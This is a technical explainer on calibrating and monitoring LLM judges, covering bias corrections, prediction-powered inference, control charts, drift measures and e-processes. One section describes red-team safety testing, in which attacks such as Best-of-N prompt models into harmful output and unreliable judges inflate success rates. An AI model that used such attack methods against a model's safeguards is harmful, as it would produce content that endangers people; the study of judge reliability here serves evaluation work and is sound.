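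In practice, the team has to estimate q1 and q0 from the labelled items, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of items with only a judge score, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good items with human labels. Scoring more items with the judge reduces only the first term. The other two terms depend on the human labels, and they dominate in most monitoring because judge scores are cheap enough to make n large. The denominator makes the correction imprecise for weak judges. If q0 + q1 − 1 is 0.2, the correction multiplies the standard error by five.

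A noisy correction can make a judge's rankings less accurate. Lee and colleagues tested their correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They set aside 10% of the votes for calibration and ranked six models by their estimated win rates, repeating this over 100 random splits. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the correction raised the share of splits with all six models in the right order from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, it lowered that share from 86% to 46%. The correction helped GPT-4.1 only when calibration used 40% of the votes, raising the share from 61% to 75%.

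The same approach works for a judge with more than two possible scores, but a table replaces q1 and q0. The table shows how often the judge gives each score to items that deserve each score. For a six-point scale, it contains 30 separate error rates, so a team needs many more labels, especially for rare scores.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need separate error rates. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled items and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

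θ_PPI = p − (1/m) Σ_j (judge_j − human_j)

where m is the number of labelled items. If the judge passes 75.0% of the labelled sample and people pass 78.6%, the average error is −3.6 points, and subtracting it raises the estimate to 78.6%. The method also works for ratings from 1 to 5, since it uses only the difference between two averages.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

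θ_PPI++ = (average human label) + λ·(p − p_labelled)

Here p_labelled is the judge's pass rate on the labelled items. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ picks the λ that minimises the variance, so it relies less on a weaker judge.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with the sensitivity–specificity correction. The variance of ordinary PPI is

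Var(θ_PPI) = p(1 − p)/n + [ d − (θ − p)² ]/m

where d is the share of items on which the judge and the human label disagree. Nothing in this formula divides by q0 + q1 − 1, so a weak judge does less damage. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the sensitivity–specificity correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, provided that the labelled items are a random sample of the items under evaluation.

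The table applies their formulas to the judge in the example, with 10,000 judged items and 200 randomly chosen items that also have human labels.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±5.7 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | ±6.5 |
| PPI | ±4.9 |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 |

The sensitivity–specificity correction is less precise here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena. When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can be more precise than the human labels used to make it. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

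The differences were larger on real data. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with human labels for 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. The judges were weak, with q0 + q1 − 1 between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the sensitivity–specificity correction. Intervals from raw judge scores were narrow, but for several combinations of judge and models they never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits.

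### What happens when something changes

The best reason to choose PPI++ is its precision, but all these results assume that the labelled items still represent the current ones, and a monitor often uses labels from months ago. The table shows what each method would report if a team kept its old labels and old judge scores for the labelled items while something changed. The table ignores sampling noise, and PPI++ uses λ = 0.63, the best value before the change.

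| What changed | True share of good items | Pass rate | Sensitivity–specificity | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.6% | 75.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Specificity fell to 0.7 | 78.6% | 77.1% | 81.6% | 80.7% | 79.9% |
| Sensitivity fell to 0.8 | 78.6% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Fewer items were good | 50.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 58.6% | 66.0% |

In the second row, the judge has become more lenient with bad items, and nothing else has changed. The pass rate rises to 0.786 × 0.9 + 0.214 × 0.3 = 0.771. The old correction turns this into (0.771 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.816, a false improvement of three points. The raw pass rate rose by only two points, so the correction magnified the drift. The raw rate of 0.771 was also closer to the true rate of 0.786 than the corrected rate was.

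If sensitivity changes by Δq1 and specificity by Δq0, the error in the corrected figure is

[ θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

When most items are good, a change in sensitivity matters more than an equal change in specificity. A fall of 0.1 in sensitivity makes quality appear to drop by 11 points, while the same fall in specificity makes it appear to rise by three. The two effects can also cancel, leaving the pass rate unchanged even though the judge has changed.

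Confidence intervals do little to prevent a false conclusion here. With 10,000 judged items before and after the change, the false rise in the second row is about 3.5 times its standard error. A team comparing the two periods would call the rise statistically significant, because it would use the same error rates for both periods and uncertainty in those rates would not explain the difference.

If only the judge has changed, the team can fix this without new human labels by running the new judge on the old labelled items and estimating q1 and q0 again. With q0 = 0.7, the formula returns (0.771 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.786, the correct answer. But q0 is hard to estimate because there are few bad items. A random sample of 200 would contain about 43, and a fall in specificity from 0.8 to 0.7 would add only about four wrong passes.

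The ranking of the methods reverses in the last row, where the system produces fewer good answers, or users send it harder tasks, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The sensitivity–specificity correction is exactly right because its formula makes no assumption about how many items are good. PPI is wrong by nearly nine points and PPI++ by 16, because the judge's average error depends on the mix of good and bad items. Lee and colleagues ran simulations in which the true share of good items stayed at 50% while the share in the labelled sample ranged from 25% to 75%, and found that only the sensitivity–specificity correction remained unbiased.

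### When the inputs change the error rates

The sensitivity–specificity correction can also fail, because a judge's error rates usually depend on what it is judging. Suppose half of the bad answers contain obvious mistakes, which the judge catches 95% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which it catches 65% of the time. Its overall specificity is 0.8. If the share of obvious mistakes falls to one in six, the specificity falls to 0.7, and the old correction shows the same false improvement as in the table. The judge itself has not changed, so running it again on the old labelled items would still give 0.8. The team would need labels for new items to find the problem.

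Separate error rates for each group would solve this, and Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them for groups such as short and long answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to handle many groups at once for judges that compare two answers. The judge outputs its confidence that people would prefer the first answer, and the method adjusts these confidences until they match human preferences on average, both within each group and within each band of confidence. The groups can be defined by which answer came first, which is longer, or whether a model from the judge's own family wrote one of them.

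A judge that looks well calibrated overall can be badly wrong within such groups. If it overrates long answers by 10 points and underrates short ones by 10, the errors cancel when the groups are equally common. If long answers grow to 80% of the total, the average becomes 6 points too high. In tests on five datasets, the method reduced the errors within groups and improved the judge's predictions. It can also correct the judge's errors on groups that nobody has named, but unlike for named groups, this works only if the method's input, a numerical summary of the text, captures those errors.

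### Safety judges under attack

Input shift can be extreme in safety testing, where researchers attack a model with prompts designed to make it produce harmful text and a judge decides which attacks succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges when the attack, the model under attack or the subject matter differed from the data on which developers had validated them. The study covered five attack methods and four open-weight models, with human labels for 6,642 outputs. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and attack, four widely used safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average, although earlier validation studies had reported high agreement with people.

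The test was unusually hard because the researchers labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People agreed with StrongREJECT on 1,437 of them, or 22%. Most of the sample is therefore harmless outputs that look harmful to a judge, so it can't show how accurate the four judges are on ordinary traffic. But flagged outputs count as successful attacks, so wrongly flagged ones inflate reported success rates.

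The researchers correct for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful. Precision depends on both the judge's error rates and how many harmful outputs an attack produces, so a value measured on one attack may be wrong for another.

A judge is also more likely to raise at least one false alarm when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, which generates responses to many altered versions of a prompt and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, used up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. Even a judge with a specificity of 0.99 wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

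### One calibration for two systems

Teams also reuse a calibration when they compare two systems, or when they replace a system and keep the old error rates. This saves labels, but it assumes the judge makes the same errors on both systems' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma 3's lead, with 95% confidence intervals.

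| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Sensitivity–specificity, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Sensitivity–specificity, separate for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

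The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction widened its apparent lead from 12.7 to 33.0 points with Mistral Large as the judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 points with Gemma 4 31B. The reason lies in the formula. When both systems share q0 and q1, the corrected difference between them is simply

θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Dividing the raw difference between two systems' scores by a number between 0 and 1 makes it larger and keeps its sign. If the judge's bias has put the wrong system ahead, applying the same correction to both systems will increase that system's apparent lead.

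Fiedler proposes two checks based on J = q0 + q1 − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. J should be well above zero for each of the two systems being compared, and the difference between their values, ΔJ, should be close to zero. Both checks failed in biology, where Mistral Large, as the judge, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so it could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from wrong ones.

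A shared calibration can pass the checks and still give wrong results. In mathematics, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the confidence intervals for ΔJ included zero. Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the shared correction put it 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. PPI++ with separate labels gave estimates within about a point of the truth. It was the most reliable method overall, though in biology it estimated Gemma 3's lead at roughly three times its true size.

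The checks also require much of the labelling that sharing is meant to avoid, since estimating J for each system requires labels for each system. When J is low or ΔJ is large, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

### Auditing a calibration before reusing it

A team can test whether an old calibration still works by labelling a small new sample. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) makes this test a routine step. Its method, CJE, starts with trusted labels for a small share of items, such as 5%, and uses them to fit a curve that predicts the label from the judge score. The curve is fitted by isotonic regression, which finds the closest fit to the labels among all curves that never fall as the judge score rises. On the items used to fit the curve, the predictions have the same average as the labels.

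An optional first stage adds other information, such as answer length, which helps because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. The method then converts all the judge scores, averages them and, like PPI, corrects the result with the average error on the labelled items. To get confidence intervals, it refits the curve on many random resamples of the data, so the intervals include the uncertainty from having few labels.

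The audit comes before the team applies the curve to a new system, period or user group. The team labels a small sample from the new setting and tests whether the average error is zero:

average of (label − predicted label) = 0

If the test fails, the team fits a new curve or declines to report an absolute score.

Landesberg and Narayan tested CJE on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five versions of a system. With labels for 5% of the items, CJE put 99% of pairs of versions in the right order, at one fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Across all the amounts of data they tried, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly. The 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while CJE's contained it about 95% of the time.

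A curve fitted on the base version passed the audit for a near-copy, a version with a premium model, and a version with a different system prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, whose labels averaged 0.31 lower than the curve predicted, so without the audit the team would have overestimated that version's quality. Every version answered the same user prompts, so the failure came from the judge scoring a different style of answer. Monitoring the prompts would not have revealed it.

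The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can predict a reference judge's scores. It did not test how well the cheap judge would predict human labels. The audit also checks only the overall average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. When this matters, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average error within each tenth of the score range.

A small audit reliably finds only large errors. For a pass/fail judge, the isotonic curve gives essentially the same estimates as PPI++ in the earlier table. The estimate was 16 points too high when the share of good items fell to 50%, and an audit of about 40 labels would have an 80% chance of detecting that error at the 5% significance level. When specificity fell to 0.7, the estimate was only 1.3 points too high, and an audit would need about 4,800 labels for the same chance of detecting the error.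 Some organisations keep labelling samples from their live products, but few could afford that many labels for each check. Scoring the old items again is a much cheaper way to detect small changes in the judge itself.

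## Which statistical tests detect a change in the scores?

A team can track its judge's daily average score, the judge's errors on newly labelled items, or its new scores for old items. All of these move a little by chance, so the team needs a rule for deciding when a movement is too large to ignore. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. A control chart plots a statistic over time and triggers an alarm when it crosses a limit.

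Suppose a judge scores 120 items a day on a 1–5 scale and normally gives 10% of them a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5. The mean is 3 and the variance of a single score is 1.2, so the daily mean has a standard error of √(1.2/120) = 0.1.

### Three control charts

A Shewhart chart plots each day's mean and raises an alarm when it falls outside

μ ± 3σ

where μ is the normal mean and σ is the standard error of the daily mean. Here the limits are 2.7 and 3.3. If nothing changes, chance puts a day outside them 0.27% of the time. The average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm, is therefore about 370 days. If the mean rises to 3.1 and stays there, each day has only a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, and the alarm takes 44 days on average. The chart is slow because it judges each day alone, so a month of slightly high days counts for nothing.

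A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the small excesses. It first expresses each day's mean x_t in standard errors, z_t = (x_t − μ)/σ, and then keeps two sums, one for rises and one for falls:

C⁺_t = max(0, C⁺_{t−1} + z_t − k)

C⁻_t = max(0, C⁻_{t−1} − z_t − k)

Both sums start at zero, and an alarm is raised when either exceeds a limit h. An allowance k is subtracted each day to keep ordinary noise from building up. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Suppose the mean has risen to 3.1 and the next five days come in at 3.12, 3.05, 3.18, 3.02 and 3.14. The upper sum is then 0.7, 0.7, 2.0, 1.7 and 2.6, already halfway to the limit, although no single day came near 3.3. The sum gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day on average, so the alarm takes about ten days.

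The allowance should be half the shift that the team wants to catch. The reason comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up how much better each observation fits "the mean has shifted by δ" than "nothing has changed". For normally distributed data, the logarithm of that ratio is

δ·z_t − δ²/2 = δ·(z_t − δ/2)

so a CUSUM with k = δ/2 adds up exactly this evidence, apart from a constant factor. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this choice detects a shift of δ faster than any other chart with the same average run length when nothing has changed.

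An EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart instead averages all past days, with the most weight on recent ones:

E_t = λ·x_t + (1 − λ)·E_{t−1}

After the first couple of weeks, the EWMA chart's limits settle at μ ± L·σ·√(λ/(2 − λ)). In the example, λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938 give limits of 2.90 and 3.10. A larger λ gives more weight to the latest day and makes the chart behave more like a Shewhart chart.

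The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for all three. The table converts the chapter's shifts into points on the example's scale.

| Lasting rise in the daily mean | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | EWMA (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 days | 465 days | 465 days | 370 days |
| 0.05 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
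| 0.2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects a lasting rise of 0.1 four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for jumps of 0.3 or more, and then only slightly. Many factories run both charts together and accept the false alarms from each.

When a CUSUM raises an alarm, it also gives an estimate of the new mean, μ + σ·(k + C⁺/N), where N is the number of days since the sum was last zero. If the sum reaches 5.2 after ten days, the estimate is 3 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.52) = 3.10. After repairing a judge, a team can start both sums at h/2 instead of zero, in case the repair failed. This head start cuts the time to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the run length without a change falls only from 465 days to 430.

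### What to plot, and how many charts

A chart of means doesn't show when a judge starts to bunch its scores around the same average, so the textbook chapter recommends a second chart for the spread. A CUSUM designed to monitor spread takes about 34 observations to detect a 32% rise in the standard deviation, while a Shewhart chart with the same false alarm rate takes 158. A team with 120 scores a day can just plot each day's standard deviation. A sharp fall in it would have revealed the problem with the version of Mistral-Small that gave 93% of research proposals the same score.

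The same formulas work on other series. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a CUSUM of how often clinicians disagree with a judge on audited cases. Landesberg and Narayan suggest CUSUM or EWMA charts of the judge's errors on fixed items. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends process control for judges' score distributions. All three are proposals without results from a running system.

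Each extra chart adds false alarms. Twenty independent Shewhart charts, one for each customer or language, would together raise a false alarm about every 18 days. For many series, Landesberg and Narayan suggest controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false.

### When the limits are wrong

The run lengths in the table hold only if the team knows μ and σ, but in practice it estimates them from a baseline period. In the textbook chapter's simulation, the usual method with 25 small samples underestimated σ by more than 10% about one time in ten. A 10% underestimate narrows the three-sigma limits to 2.7 true standard errors, so false alarms come every 144 days on average instead of every 370.

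An error in μ is worse for a CUSUM. A baseline of 25 days leaves the mean uncertain by 0.1/√25 = 0.02, or a fifth of a standard error. Even an error this small accumulates, because the chart adds it to its sum every day. Gandy and Kvaløy propose resampling the baseline data many times and widening the limits until the run length without a change reaches its target in 90% of the resamples. In the textbook chapter's example, with 100 baseline observations, this raised the EWMA's multiplier L from 2.938 to 3.384. Gandy and Kvaløy found that such changes delay real alarms only slightly.

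The standard error of 0.1 is also correct only if the 120 items are independent. Suppose they come from 12 conversations with ten scored answers each, and scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the daily mean is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and limits at 2.7 and 3.3 would produce a false alarm about every 34 days. A team can avoid this by estimating the standard error from how much its daily means vary.

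### Distances between distributions

Software for monitoring machine learning models often compares whole distributions instead of means, and three measures are common. Let p_s be the share of items that received score s in the baseline period, and q_s the share that receives it now.

The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit scores, is

PSI = Σ_s (q_s − p_s) · ln(q_s/p_s)

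By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means no important change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The index is infinite if a score has disappeared, so software usually replaces zeros with a small number.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m_s = (p_s + q_s)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ_s p_s · log(p_s/m_s) + ½ Σ_s q_s · log(q_s/m_s)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no scores in common. The maximum is 1 bit with base-2 logarithms, or ln 2 (about 0.693) with natural logarithms.

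The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of items at or below each score.

Suppose the judge's shares change from 10/20/40/20/10% to 5/15/40/25/15%. The mean rises from 3.0 to 3.3, an increase of three standard errors. The table compares this change with one in which the judge uses the extremes more often but the mean stays at 3.0, with shares of 20/10/40/10/20%.

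| Measure | Higher scores (5/15/40/25/15) | More extreme scores (20/10/40/10/20) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean | +0.3 | 0 |
| PSI | 0.080 | 0.277 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.014 bits | 0.049 bits |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The PSI stays below its usual threshold for the first change, although a rise of this size would occur by chance on only about one day in 700. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also misses it. With 120 items and a well-known baseline, the test's limit at the 5% level is about 1.36/√120 = 0.124, which is too strict for a scale with only five values. The ranking of the methods reverses for the second change, where the PSI is well above 0.25 but a chart of means shows nothing because the mean does not change.

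A test of the whole distribution is less likely to detect a shift in the mean than a test of the mean alone, because it also allows for every other way the shares could move. For the first change, Pearson's chi-squared statistic is 9.0, the square of the three standard errors by which the mean moved, so all of the evidence for a change comes from the mean. A test of the mean alone gives a p-value of 0.003. The chi-squared test gives 0.06, because it compares the same 9.0 with what chance produces across four independent ways the shares can change. A team that wants to catch both kinds of change can chart the mean and a distance.

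The fixed threshold also does not account for the number of items. Even if nothing has changed, a day's shares differ from the baseline by chance, and the PSI is then about (number of possible scores − 1)/n on average, where n is the number of items that day. For 120 items, that is 0.033, and a threshold of 0.1 gives a false alarm about every two months. With 30 items a day, it would give one on roughly half of all days. With 12,000 items a day, it would almost never give a false alarm, but it would also miss the rise of 0.3, even though the rise would then be 30 standard errors.

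A team can derive the threshold from its baseline scores by drawing 120 items at random several thousand times, recording each sample's distance from the baseline, and setting the threshold at a value that few samples exceed. The PSI threshold that gives the same false alarm rate as a three-sigma chart is about 0.135 for samples of 120 items and 0.0014 for samples of 12,000.

### A threshold that no change can reach

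A borrowed threshold can be far too high to detect a change in the scores. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that runs teams of AI agents and has panels of LLM judges check their work. It compares each judge's score distribution with a reference and suspends the judge from voting when the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeds 0.877. If half of the judges drift at once, it recalibrates them all. The rise of 0.3 in the example gives a divergence of 0.014 bits, about one sixtieth of the threshold.

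The published formula doesn't give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693, which is too low to trigger the alarm. With base 2, the maximum is 1, but the divergence reaches it only when the old and new distributions have no scores in common. In the example, the largest possible divergence from the baseline is 0.758 bits, which occurs if the judge gives every item a 5. The monitor would therefore miss every possible change in the shares of the five scores. The alarm could sound only if the judge gave nearly every item a score that fewer than about 4% of items used to receive.

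The number probably came from a different quantity. Bhardwaj took it from an earlier framework for checking the behaviour of AI agents, and uses the symbol Θ for it. A later paper on that framework, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), defines Θ as a reliability index, where high values are good. The index is a weighted sum of an agent's compliance with its rules, its lack of drift and two other terms. The divergence is one part of the drift term and measures changes in the agent's actions. A reliability of 0.877 could be a sensible target for an agent, but it gives no basis for deciding how far a judge's scores may move.

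### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Many dashboards use neither a chart nor a distance. They run an ordinary significance test each day and raise an alarm when the p-value falls below 5%. If nothing has changed and each test uses new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is

1 − 0.95^n

This is 40% after 10 days, 79% after 30 and more than 99% after 100. The average run length is only 20 days.

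Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each day separately, makes false alarms accumulate more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data and tend to agree. The chance of at least one false alarm is still about 19% after ten tests and 25% after twenty. It approaches 100% as testing continues, because the running average eventually crosses any limit set at a fixed number of standard errors. The rolling test that Li tried, which raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams, falls between testing each day separately and testing all the data so far.

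Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests would control the total error, but a monitor has no planned end. Control charts instead fix the average frequency of false alarms. An average run length of 370 days still means a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. That may be fine for a dashboard, but if an alarm stops a product or starts an investigation of a supplier, a team may want to limit the chance of ever raising a false one.

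### Building an e-process from bets

An e-process gives that guarantee. It is a running measure of evidence that a team can check at any time without inflating false alarms. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build one from a series of bets. Let z_t be a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an item that fails and 0 for one that passes. The hypothesis under test is that the expected loss never exceeds a level ε, whatever has happened so far. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against this hypothesis at each step:

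M_t = M_{t−1} · (1 + λ_t·(z_t − ε))

M_t is the wealth after t items, and λ_t is the size of the bet, which may depend on earlier results but not on the current one. λ_t must stay between 0 and 1/ε so that the wealth can't become negative. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the expected wealth after the next item is at most the current wealth.

Ville's inequality then limits how often the bettor can get rich by luck:

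P(M_t ≥ 1/δ at any time t) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the bettor's wealth reaches 20. If there is no real violation, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, and the chance of getting there is p. The average final wealth is then at least 20p. Without a violation the game is fair at best, so the average can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, and p can't exceed 1/20.

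For a product whose failure rate should be no more than 20%, ε is 0.2. A bet of λ = 1.25 multiplies the wealth by 1 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 2 after each failure and by 1 − 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.75 after each pass. If exactly 20% of items fail, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, as it should be for a fair bet. Here is a run with a bad streak:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
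| Result | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Wealth | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 3.38 | 6.75 | 13.50 | 27.00 |

The wealth exceeds 20 at the ninth item, which triggers the alarm. The team could have checked the wealth after every item, or stopped early and resumed later, and the 5% limit would still hold. The bettor would bet on passes to detect inflated scores instead of falling quality.

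How quickly the test raises an alarm depends on the size of the bet. The factors 2 and 0.75 are the best choice if the true failure rate has risen to 40%, and an alarm then takes about 30 items. If the rate has risen only to 25%, the same bet is too large, and the wealth tends to shrink even though the product has become worse. The best bet is then λ = 0.31, which takes about 400 items to raise an alarm. The bettor is allowed to use earlier results, so practical methods adjust the bet as evidence comes in.

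A late change takes longer to detect. Suppose the first 50 items fail at the normal rate, with 10 failures and 40 passes. The wealth falls to 2^10 × 0.75^40 = 0.01. If the failure rate then jumps to 40%, the bettor must first win back the losses, so the alarm takes about 70 items instead of 30. The longer the product works well, the longer the delay, unless the bettor stops betting when the evidence is weak or the team regularly starts a new process.

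A CUSUM handles this by resetting. With k = 0.5, its upper sum is exactly the logarithm of the wealth of a bettor who expects a rise of one standard error and whose wealth is reset to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The limit h = 5 corresponds to a wealth of e^5, or about 148. The resets let the chart react quickly after a long quiet period, but they also give the bettor unlimited chances to reach the limit by luck. A CUSUM will therefore eventually raise a false alarm, whereas an e-process may never raise one.

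The guarantee holds even if items are dependent, as long as the expected loss given everything seen so far stays at or below ε. If one user sends 30 very hard requests in a row, the expected failure rate during that session may be above 20% even though the long-run rate is normal. An alarm would then correctly detect the session's high failure rate, but it could mislead the team into thinking the product had become worse overall. A team can reduce this risk by shuffling each day's items or betting on daily averages.

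### Risk monitoring with few labels

The losses in an e-process can be the judge's own verdicts, but then an alarm may reflect a change in the judge. Human labels avoid this problem but are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines verdicts with human labels by applying prediction-powered inference at every step. The method uses a few new human labels each time, so it doesn't rely on a calibration from months ago.

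At step t, the method estimates the product's error rate, r_t, with the PPI++ formula, using losses in place of pass rates. It uses past data to update the weight on the judge. Because the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same period, the judge's bias cancels on average, and a worse judge only makes the estimate noisier.

The monitor then averages r_1 to r_t and subtracts a margin to get a lower bound that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the sum of the normal error rate, a margin for uncertainty about that rate, and a tolerance the team has chosen. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, without assumptions about the judge's accuracy or the type of shift.

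One test of the method used a small Qwen model that answered questions from several public benchmarks, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled items at each step. From step 200, the test also included questions that the model couldn't answer, and the average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the labelled items raised one at about step 530. In a similar test with images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at step 760 and the labels-only monitor at step 800, while a monitor without labels never raised one.

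The gain is modest, about 30 labels out of 530, and depends on the judge. With the adjustable weight, the alarm came at step 509 on average when a 3-billion-parameter model supplied the predictions and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. The experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay every alarm.

Much of the delay occurs because the method monitors the average error rate since the start. After 200 good steps, it took 80 steps of bad answers to lift the average over the limit. By the same arithmetic, it would take 800 after 2,000 good steps. That average suits a team that cares about total harm over a product's life. A team that wants to detect a change from last week would have to restart the average regularly or use one of the charts.

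### Lessons from educational testing

Testing companies were monitoring graders this way long before LLM judges existed. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used both human graders and an automated system, e-rater, to score TOEFL and GRE essays. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) examines methods for tracking both over time, so that ETS could detect and correct changes in severity. *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) does the same for speech, using Shewhart charts. Testing programmes also slip responses that experts have already scored into graders' normal work, as described in *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (Center for Assessment). Graders who miss a set standard on these responses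 may need retraining or lose the job.

Seasons were an early difficulty. The average score on a language test can rise and fall with the time of year because different people take it. Lee and von Davier (2013), in *Monitoring Scale Scores over Time via Quality Control Charts*, combined Shewhart and CUSUM charts with a seasonal adjustment, and tested the methods on altered data from 71 administrations of a large language exam. One way to adjust is harmonic regression, which fits a smooth cycle with period P:

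x_t = a + b·sin(2πt/P) + c·cos(2πt/P) + e_t

The team then charts the remainder e_t, which is the part of the score that the season doesn't explain.

Judge scores for workplace software follow a weekly version of this cycle. Suppose the mean in the example is 0.2 lower at weekends than on weekdays because different people use the product. A Shewhart chart with limits at 2.7 and 3.3 would raise a false alarm about every 45 days instead of every 370, mostly on Saturdays and Sundays. Widening the limits would stop these alarms but hide real changes on weekdays. Comparing each day with the normal mean for that day of the week avoids the extra false alarms without losing sensitivity.

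Lee and von Davier also checked for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring observations to resemble each other. Autocorrelation can remain after a seasonal adjustment, for example when a news event changes what users ask about for several days. If the means of neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3, their sum over a month varies about 35% more than if the days were independent. A CUSUM then crosses its limit too often, because it counts one unusual event as many separate pieces of evidence.

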